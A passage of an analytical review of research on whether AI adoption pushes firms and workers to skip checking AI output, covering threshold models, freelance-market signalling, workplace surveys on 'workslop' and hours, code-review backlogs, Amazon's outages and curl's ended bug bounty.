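The same sensitivity appears when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As long as the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's thresholds differ, stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 adopt. Just above that, nearly all of them do, because a few more people with low thresholds are enough to trigger adoption by those in the middle.

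Two professions with similar people, tools and pressures may therefore end up with very different habits. Chance alone could cause the difference. Granovetter calculated that if groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody or only one person acts in just over half of them. Whom people watch also matters. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, the most common result in most of his simulations of the first group was that only one person acted.

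A profession full of unchecked AI work does not necessarily have more careless members than one without it. The threshold model is less useful for prediction, because one would need to know the whole spread of thresholds, and a survey that reported only the average would not be enough. In the simple version, people also never change back, whereas a firm that has stopped checking can start again.

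### When careful work looks like any other

Before generative AI, a client could often guess how much work had gone into a document by looking at it, because specific, well-written text took time to produce. Economists call such evidence a signal. It is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it too hard to imitate.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened to one such signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job, and used click records to estimate how long applicants had spent on them.

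Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the proposal was a useful signal. People who spent more time on it wrote more closely tailored text and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. In the last four months of the data, from late March 2024, the same increase was equivalent to a $14.85 price cut. By then the score no longer predicted a five-star rating, although the time people had spent still did.

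The website introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored slightly lower. The value of a good proposal began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the website added its tool. This timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

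Employers also had more applications to read. The average job attracted 63 after ChatGPT, up from 29 before, mainly because there were 46% more applicants and each applied somewhat more often. Yet employers seriously considered only about 17 applications per job, up from 12. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring*, applicants who find it harder to get noticed apply for more jobs, including some that don't suit them, which makes the problem worse for everyone.

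The pressure here differs from that in the contest. An applicant who writes a plain proposal by hand now loses less than before, because employers give less weight to how good proposals are. Reputation has become more valuable. Galdin and Silbert estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the website's reputation score used to be worth $27.96 and is now worth $46.24. That should give established freelancers a reason to check their work, but it gives little reason to newcomers, who have no reputation to lose and make up 84% of applicants in the later period.

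Something similar could happen to the work itself. A full list of sources in a report used to suggest that someone had looked them up. If an AI system can produce the same list in seconds, the client can't tell Alder's report from Birch's and has no reason to pay more for Alder's. Wang calls this "effort laundering" among research assistants. An assistant uses AI to produce polished routine work with little thought, and the professor can't tell.

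The problem can also arise inside a firm, without any rivals. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models one employer and one employee. The employer sees whether the work succeeds but not how carefully the employee did it. The key assumption is that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only a little easier, if at all.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the employer. Careful work always succeeds and costs the employee 4 in effort, while adequate work succeeds half the time and costs 1. The employee could net 1 elsewhere. A bonus for success makes careful work worthwhile only if it is at least 6, the point at which either kind of work leaves the employee with 2 on average. The employer then keeps 4. If the employer instead paid a flat wage of 2 and accepted adequate work, it would keep only 5 − 2 = 3 on average.

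AI cuts the effort of adequate work to 0.5 and leaves careful work at 4. To keep getting careful work, the employer would have to raise the bonus to 7, which would leave the employer 3. A flat wage of 1.5 leaves the employer 3.5, so the employer stops paying for care. The employer's payoff falls from 4 before AI to 3.5, and the employee's falls from 2 to 1.

The employer and the employee both lose, but the employee still has a reason to start using AI. Under the old bonus of 6, adequate work done with AI is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the employee, while careful work is worth only 2. The employer can't easily forbid AI use because it can't see it. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% of the firms surveyed used personal AI tools for work.

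Other firms affect the employer's decision through the job market. In this example, the employer keeps paying for careful work after AI arrives if the employee could get more than 1.5 elsewhere. In a larger version of the model, Fahn and colleagues show that lower profits can lead firms to advertise fewer jobs, leaving employees with worse alternatives. If this lowers the employee's alternative from 1.6 to 1.4, the employer also stops paying for care. Firms can therefore follow one another into unchecked work even if they don't compete for customers.

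### When following is ordinary progress

Good tools also spread because people who don't use them lose business to faster rivals. Accountants who kept paper ledgers had to learn to use spreadsheets or lose clients, and hardly anyone would call that a trap. Granovetter lists the spread of innovations as the first application of his model, in which one person's adoption can prompt the next whether the innovation is good or bad. Even if AI use spreads quickly, or people feel they have no choice, that doesn't show they would be better off without it.

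Small changes to the contest turn it into a case of this kind. Suppose clients buy more when reports are plentiful, spending 20 instead of 10 when both firms skip checking. Each firm then gets 10 − 3 = 7, more than the 5 it got when both checked. The firms gain from the race whenever total spending rises above 16. Dasdan acknowledges that demand might grow and that buyers would benefit from lower prices. The model leaves buyers out, so it can't show that society as a whole loses.

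Clients may also get better at finding errors. With a penalty of 60, a firm that skips checking expects to lose 3 if the client catches it 5% of the time and 6 if the client catches it 10% of the time. That increase is enough to make both firms check. Similarly, employers who can verify how carefully people work can pay for care directly, and in Fahn and colleagues' model AI then raises profits or leaves them unchanged.

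The AI's work might also be as good as what it replaces. If two unchecked reports contain no more harmful errors than one checked report, the firms lose nothing by skipping the check. They still earn 5 each, and the client gets twice as many reports. If better AI only cuts the expected loss from 3 to 1, each firm's gain from skipping rises from 2 to 4, and its loss when both skip falls from 3 to 1.

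Even where AI has damaged a signal, the total loss may be small. Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market with proposals that carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, and employers gained slightly because they paid lower wages.

Finally, a firm can adopt AI and keep its checks, as Alder did in the original story. If a client needs only one reliable report, the firm gains nothing by producing a second, so it can use the time AI saves to check the first.

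| | A trap | Ordinary spread of a good tool |
|---|---|---|
| What wins the work | Producing more or faster than rivals | Meeting the buyer's needs |
| Demand | Fixed, or grows too little to make up for the cost of errors | Grows enough for suppliers to gain even when all of them adopt |
| Errors | Buyers find them late or never | Buyers find them soon and make the supplier pay |
| Quality | Unchecked output does more harm than the checked work it replaces | Unchecked output does no more harm |
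| Agreements | Rivals can't tell who is checking, or can't enforce a deal | Rivals have no need of one |

One entry in the right-hand column can be enough to remove the trap for the firms. If extra output wins nothing, neither firm has a reason to skip checks, however rarely clients find errors. Growing demand is the exception, because it can make the race profitable for the firms without making it good for anyone else. In a market of 20, both firms are happy to skip checks, but the client may lose more from the errors than it gains from the extra reports.

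## Do employers expect more once some workers use AI?

When Alder delivered early, the client noticed and shortened the deadline. In an office, a manager usually sets the pace. Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, argues that when staff finish sooner, managers notice, give them more work, and treat each gain as the new minimum. She calls this an "efficiency trap". She did not measure it, and some managers may not notice that a task has become quicker, or may let their staff keep the time they save. Other researchers have since studied parts of the process.

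### A company that gave no orders

For *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal message channels and held more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

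The employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Product managers and designers began writing code. People typed prompts over lunch or in meetings, and some sent one last prompt before leaving so the AI could work while they were away. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but worked the same amount or more.

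Expectations of speed also rose as people saw how fast others were working and got used to it. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Expectations can apparently rise this way without pressure from a rival firm or a demand from a manager.

Ranganathan and Ye warn that overwork can impair judgment and lead to errors, but they don't report how many errors people made or how much they checked. Engineers checked more than before because they had to review and correct code that colleagues in other jobs had written with AI. The study also covers only one company and doesn't compare it with a similar company without AI, so it can't rule out other reasons for a busy 2025, such as a product launch or a hiring freeze.

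### Managers who pretend that AI works

For *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months. They told her that executives wanted to see enthusiasm for AI, and that the weak job market made them afraid to disappoint. Some had written an error-free draft themselves and pretended that it came from an AI tool that had failed to produce a single coherent version.

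These managers did the opposite of passing on unchecked output. But an executive who hears that AI wrote a clean draft may expect the next team to work just as fast with it. Expectations can rise because of gains that never happened, and the next team may not have time to write its own draft by hand.

Interviews are good at showing that something happens and how people explain it, and a survey would probably never have asked about drafts falsely credited to AI. But interviews are much worse at showing how often something happens. Enriquez doesn't say how she chose the 50 managers or how many of them had pretended to use AI. She also started the project partly to see whether problems she knew from gig work were appearing in offices.

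Interviews also can't establish what caused the pressure. A manager may blame AI for a workload that would have grown anyway after budget cuts, and he can't know how much work he would have had without AI. Ranganathan and Ye could at least compare what people told them with what they saw people do.

Survey results differ on how common this kind of pretending is. In October 2026, a survey by the analytics company Visier found that 48% of 1,000 full-time US employees exaggerated how much they used AI or how well they understood it (PCWPlus, *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*). Two months earlier, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that employees surveyed by the software company WalkMe had largely stopped faking AI expertise. Both results could be right, because exaggerating how much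 one uses AI is different from faking expertise.

### Targets, appraisals and promotion

Many employers now consider skill with AI when they assess their staff. The HR software company HiBob surveyed 1,200 people who make decisions about AI in the US, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 67% said their organisation linked skill with AI to promotion, 50% to performance ratings and 28% to pay (Tilo, 2026, *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work*).

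These figures show pressure to use AI, but not pressure to produce more. An employee could earn a good rating by using AI slowly and checking everything. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives them no credit for saving time. That removes one reason to skip checks, though speed can still impress a manager.

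Careful work is also hard to reward if managers can't recognise it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that managers in Singapore struggle to tell whose thinking is behind the work they assess and how much of that work AI did. In Fahn and colleagues' model, an employer who can't observe how carefully people work has to pay for results instead, and may stop trying to encourage careful work when AI makes adequate work cheap.

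*How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that 54% of managers say AI has directly increased expectations at work. It also describes a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries, which Schawbel's research firm ran with the software company GoTo. In that survey, 60% of employees felt pressure to use AI to be more productive, and 43% had used AI-generated content even though they suspected it was poor or contained errors.

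The 43% knew the content they used might be wrong, so too much trust in AI can't fully explain why they used it. But Schawbel doesn't say whether they were the same people who felt pressure. If employees who felt no pressure used doubtful content just as often, carelessness would be a better explanation than pressure.

### Longer hours in the US, no change in Denmark

If employers expect more, people might have to work longer. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for longer working hours in the American Time Use Survey, using responses from about 124,000 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023. Respondents account for the whole previous day in 15-minute steps. The researchers estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with the text of AI patents.

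After ChatGPT came out, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 25th. The increase was larger where a few employers dominated hiring, and where firms faced strong competition for customers. Jiang and colleagues think that customers in competitive markets receive most of the gains from AI through lower prices and better products. This leaves firms with little to share with their staff, who don't become well-off enough to choose shorter hours.

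In Denmark, by contrast, AI use seems to have had almost no effect on hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an update of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly official records and compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

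The average difference in pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% on either. In a 40-hour week, 2% is 48 minutes. The result also held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. About 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This could mean that employers had raised their expectations, but people with fixed hours and more tasks waiting would probably do the same even if expectations had not changed.

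### Why the results differ

Slow adoption could explain why average effects are small, but not why Danish workers who used chatbots every day also saw no change. Even in February 2026, only 13% of US employees used AI daily and 28% used it at least a few times a week, according to *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp's article on a Gallup survey of 23,717 people.

Slow adoption also makes the American result harder to believe. Suppose a quarter of the people in the more exposed occupations used AI regularly in 2023, and nobody in the less exposed ones did. Each user would have had to work 15 more hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours, unless their AI use also made their colleagues work longer. Jiang and colleagues measured which jobs AI could affect, not who used it, so their result might partly reflect something else that changed in those jobs in 2023, such as the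 return to offices after the pandemic.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before Ranganathan and Ye began their study. Some of the people they observed were running several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once, which was probably rare among Danish office workers a year earlier. The Danish result is therefore weak evidence of what employers expect now.

The results probably differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Official records of hours are unlikely to include a prompt that someone sends from home at nine in the evening, but a time diary could. More importantly, neither records nor diaries measure how much an employer expects someone to do in an hour. If a manager raises a target from eight reports a month to twelve and AI saves enough time to meet it, the employee works the same hours for the same pay. The Danish data show that AI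 hadn't noticeably lengthened the recorded working week, but expectations could still have risen.

Comparing users with non-users could also miss the effect of a few fast workers leading a manager to expect more of everybody, because both groups would become busier and the difference between them would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found none in the records. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about the same as non-users elsewhere, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the economy stayed at about 20%.

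They also use a model of the job market to argue that AI users can affect non-users only if the users' own pay or hours change. That makes sense for wages and hiring, but a manager who has seen one employee finish early can ask another for more work without changing anyone's pay or hours. Finding out whether managers did this would require data on targets or on how much each person produced.

Schawbel cites an analysis of activity logs by the monitoring company ActivTrak, covering 443 million hours of work at more than 1,100 organisations. Time spent on email and messaging doubled with AI, while focused work fell by 9%. This suggests that checking may suffer, because it takes concentration. However, Gallup finds that most frequent users of AI report no change in mental effort.

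### Work that lands on a colleague

When one person skips checking AI output, someone else often has to do it. The best-known attempt to measure this is the research on "workslop". In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers. According to Fortune (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

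Recipients of workslop said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp estimates that this time costs $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The annual total is roughly 40% of the staff times $186 times 12 months, so the $186 applies only to employees who receive workslop.

But BetterUp also reports that the work took only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had done it properly. Most of the 1 hour and 51 minutes therefore went on work that somebody had to do anyway. If only the extra 20 minutes count as lost, the cost falls to about $34 a month per recipient, or $1.6 million a year for the company.

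The problem is still harmful even if the smaller figure is right. A manager who looks only at the sender sees a job finished in minutes and may expect the same from others. The manager doesn't see the nearly two hours that the recipient spends on it. Passing the checking on to recipients can therefore raise expectations even when the company as a whole has gained no time.

All of these numbers depend on people's memory and judgment. Respondents had to decide which work counted as workslop, and some of it may have been ordinary bad work done without AI. The survey also doesn't show how much time colleagues lost to poor work before AI. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits from publicity about problems at work, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the figures wrong.

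The January 2026 article by Niederhoffer and colleagues uses the same 1,150 responses, so it is not a replication. It adds that about one in ten respondents thought at least half of the AI work they sent was poor. People who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to send workslop, which suggests that lack of skill, as well as pressure, contributes to the problem. In June, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) covered newer articles on the subject and repeated the cost of $9 million a year, apparently from the original estimate.

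Independent research offers some support. In the Danish survey, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Across all 11 occupations, about 35% of new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. The survey doesn't measure how much poor work people receive, but it shows that AI can create checking work for people who don't use it.

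### Rivals, orders and ambition

An employee may produce more because a competitor is faster, because a manager told her to, or because she wants to. These reasons are hard to separate in everyday work, and most of the studies were not designed to separate them.

The data are most informative about employers' encouragement of AI. Among Danish workers, 41% had used a chatbot at work if their employer took no initiative on AI, compared with 76% if their employer encouraged it but did nothing more. Entirely new tasks were also more common among users at workplaces with active initiatives, at roughly 17% compared with 8%. Employers that promote AI might differ in other ways, but the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could measure explained very little of which employers encouraged it. So employers probably affect how much people use AI and what they do with it, although many people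 start without encouragement.

Orders to use AI can also encourage low-quality work. In Niederhoffer and colleagues' survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI but had not given detailed instructions. An executive vice president complained that at their company, "Quantity and 'use of AI' is prized more than quality and effectiveness." But leaders may just be passing on pressure from elsewhere. The article describes boards that hope AI will keep their companies competitive, and the middle managers in Enriquez's interviews feared losing their jobs. A survey that asks employees only about their boss will not show how competitors influenced the boss's decision.

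Ambition alone can lead a worker to stop checking AI output. *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a freelance programmer who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. As long as clients pay the old price, she earns five times as much per hour, so she gives up five times as much income for each hour she takes off. In the extension of Huang and colleagues' model, the weak checker stopped checking once her time became about 35% more valuable and her losses from errors did not rise. An ambitious freelancer could reach that point without pressure from a rival or manager.

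Ranganathan and Ye come closest to observing workers who did more out of ambition, since the company they studied did not order employees to use AI and many enjoyed doing more. But employees could also see how much their colleagues were getting done. Someone who took on extra tasks in May because it was fun may have kept doing them in November because everyone had come to expect it, and might still have called the work voluntary.

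The evidence that pressure comes from rival firms is the weakest. Jiang and colleagues find longer hours in more competitive markets, but they explain this by who receives the gains from AI, and they don't observe firms responding to a faster competitor. The Danish data allow a rough comparison between teaching and marketing, since schools face less commercial competition than marketing departments. If rivals were the main source of pressure, one might expect AI to have changed hours more in marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between the two occupations in AI's effect on earnings or employment, but their estimates for single occupations are imprecise and don't show how much people had to produce in each hour.

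## Is software being released faster than people can review it?

Software companies record who wrote each change to their code, who reviewed it and when it reached users, so researchers can measure both output and checking. The Danish records of pay and hours did not allow this. Developers who use AI write much more code than they used to, but a lot of it now waits for a colleague to review it, and only part of the increase has reached users.

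### From a developer's screen to the user

Suppose an online shop wants to offer students 10% off. A developer changes a copy of the shop's code and opens a pull request, asking colleagues to merge the change into the shared version. Automatic tests run, and a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections and then approves it. The shop then releases the new version to its customers.

AI speeds up the writing most. An AI agent can produce the change and its tests within minutes, and can also comment on other people's pull requests. But someone still has to decide whether the change does what the shop wanted and whether it will cause problems elsewhere.

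Tests only cover what somebody thought to test. A test might confirm that an online shop's student discount reduces a $50 order to $45. It would still pass if the shop meant the discount to apply only to a student's first order and the developer misunderstood, or if customers could see each other's home addresses by changing a number in the web address. When the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can easily end up in both.

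Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have caused a new one for nearly everyone viewing their email. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

### More code, longer reviews

In early 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made experienced developers faster. METR, a non-profit research institute, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, as Willison reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

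METR began a larger experiment that August but considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment understates the benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

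Larger studies of developers' records find big increases in code but much smaller ones in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. They also followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code but made only 30% more releases, so each release contained about twice as many saved changes as before.

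Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that much of the extra code gets held up in review. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The paper's November revision covers 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

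| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Lines of code and review labor rose by almost the same percentage. If the two estimates are comparable, reviewers did about as much work per line as before AI. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams cope with the extra code by approving it without properly reviewing it, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision.

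These results are good evidence against the third link in the chain, at least at the firms in the data. The firms had a reason to check less, but they moved people into checking instead. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay to track their engineers' work may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

The queue also gives firms a reason to cut review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current speed, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten reviews by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving changes automatically, and that both look the same on a manager's dashboard. A company that approved changes automatically could outpace its rivals for months before anyone noticed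 the difference.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has already reduced human review for some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that developers submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the average change had about twice as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Houck writes in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) that reviewers in some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting.

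Meta has responded by letting routine, low-risk changes through with minimal human involvement and saving reviewers for the rest. This need not lead to unchecked output if the system can tell which changes are low-risk.

### What reviewers say about their own checks

After the interviews, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company in July and August 2026. The answers are less reassuring than the Jellyfish records. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster had become more frequent for 42% and less frequent for 13%. But the survey found no significant change in how often colleagues merged a pull request before the respondent could review it.

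In the interviews, developers gave several reasons for shallow reviews. One said colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and leave no time to review the code. A third used to read trusted colleagues' code lightly but can no longer tell how much of it they wrote or understood, so has to examine every change as if an intern had written it.

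Many authors apparently don't check their code before sending it. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were now unable to explain a change more often, and 26% said less often. One interviewee said that people "don't look at the code they're producing" and, when asked about a decision, reply that the AI made it. Some interviewees blamed too much trust in AI, which would lead to unchecked code even without deadlines or competition.

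The survey and the Jellyfish records could both be right. Reviewers might spend as long on each line as before and still feel they are doing a worse job, because code that its author doesn't understand takes longer to check. The survey also has weaknesses. It covers one company, only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those respondents had to remember what reviewing was like before AI.

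Companies that sell review tools have sponsored surveys with similar results. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by CodeRabbit, one of these companies. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents reviewed code that those same agents had written. CodeRabbit benefits if managers worry about review, so the survey adds little to the evidence from researchers with less financial interest in the results.

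### Do more errors reach users?

DORA, a Google research group, surveys software workers every year. DORA (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but also with less stable releases. The link with faster delivery had not appeared the year before. The report suggests that teams had adapted to the speed before their other systems were ready for it.

DORA's 2026 report again links AI to both speed and instability, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The post says incidents per pull request rose 242% and incidents per month rose nearly 60%. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, so they can't describe the same teams if output rose. They may come from different samples, and relying on either would be unwise.

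A third figure in the post is more modest, a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of changes that fail. This is an assumption in the report's model of costs and benefits. At those rates, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 130 would have about eight failures instead of five, and most of its customers might never notice. The evidence on defects remains mixed. DORA finds less stability, while Chen and Stratton find no clear change in bugs.

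### Quotas and rankings

If competition causes unchecked code, we would expect some developers to say they skipped a code review to meet a target, but there is little direct evidence of this. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs [pull requests] a week", and interviewees thought such numbers might count for more than other work in performance reviews. A target like this rewards developers for merging code but not for reviewing a colleague's.

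The clearest example is a mid-sized company whose management ordered staff to double their output with AI. Research at the company, cited by Newman and colleagues, found that the amount of code to review rose just as much, and that AI review then largely replaced human review. Management's order came before the loss of human checks, which fits the chain. But AI review is still a form of checking, and its effect on errors depends on how well it works.

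Rankings of AI use are weaker evidence, because employees can climb them without producing more, let alone releasing code they haven't checked. The same was true of the employer that required 200 queries. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI, and an internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on their activity on the company's coding platform. Some staff had AI agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

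### The outages at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week. During the worst, which lasted about six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional.

The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the newspaper also quoted internal documents on a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the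 Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

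Amazon seems to have tightened its checks. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 important systems had to document their changes and get two reviews. If that rule covers every change to those systems, whether people or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having made a special rule for AI.

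It is harder to establish whether AI made outages more common. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence of this, but gave no data that would let outsiders check (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). Amazon and the Financial Times had already disagreed over a smaller disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which could have happened with any tool.

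Even by Amazon's account, the March incident looks like a case of unchecked AI output, since the engineer acted on advice that might have been corrected by checking a current document. None of the reports explains why the engineer didn't check. Pressure is a plausible reason, because Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October and was pushing its developers to use AI. But an engineer with plenty of time who trusted the tool could have made the same mistake.

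### False alarms at curl

Volunteers who maintain open-source software also have to review AI-written work from strangers. The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data, which used to run a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty after receiving seven reports within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

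Even twenty reports can be a lot of work, because refuting a false one takes time. As an invented example, suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and one in 200 AI-written reports earns it. Each report earns its sender $5 on average, which is good pay for a minute's work, so people might keep sending reports even though nearly all of them are wrong. If refuting each false report takes two hours, volunteers work almost 400 hours for every real flaw reported.

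LWN describes the milder measures Stenberg had tried. He added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project concluded bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

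This is almost purely a case of bug hunters leaving the checking to the people who receive their reports, and competition plays a small part in it. Bug hunters have a reason to hurry, since bounties usually go to the first person to report a flaw. But even a hunter with no rivals would gain by sending unchecked reports, as long as good ones earned money and bad ones carried no penalty. Ending the payments removes that incentive, but also a reward for honest researchers.

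Some of those researchers used AI too. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg estimates that over a hundred reports prepared with AI's help led curl to fix something. Curl therefore had less of a problem with AI itself than with people who submitted its output without checking whether the flaws it described were real.

### Is software easier to check than other work?

Unchecked code is arguably less worrying than other unchecked work. Developers can run thousands of tests on code in minutes, but there is no similar way to test a market report. A company can also release a change to a few users first and restore the old version if something breaks.

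AI can also help with reviewing. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that he uses AI agents to sort the pull requests to his open-source projects, and that the tools that write the extra code are the best thing he has for keeping up with it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

So far, though, AI review has not eliminated the backlog. Respondents who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with a lot to review are more likely to use it. In the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. These reviewers mostly checked code they already knew, so a firm can't quickly review more code by hiring new people.

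Some software errors are easier to undo than others. If a change breaks the checkout page, customers complain and the company restores the old version the same day, having lost some orders. If a change exposes customers' addresses, nothing appears to be wrong, and the flaw may remain for months. Restoring the old version then prevents further exposure, but anyone who copied the addresses still has them. Automatic tests and quick reversal work best on visible failures, which people are also most likely to find without them.

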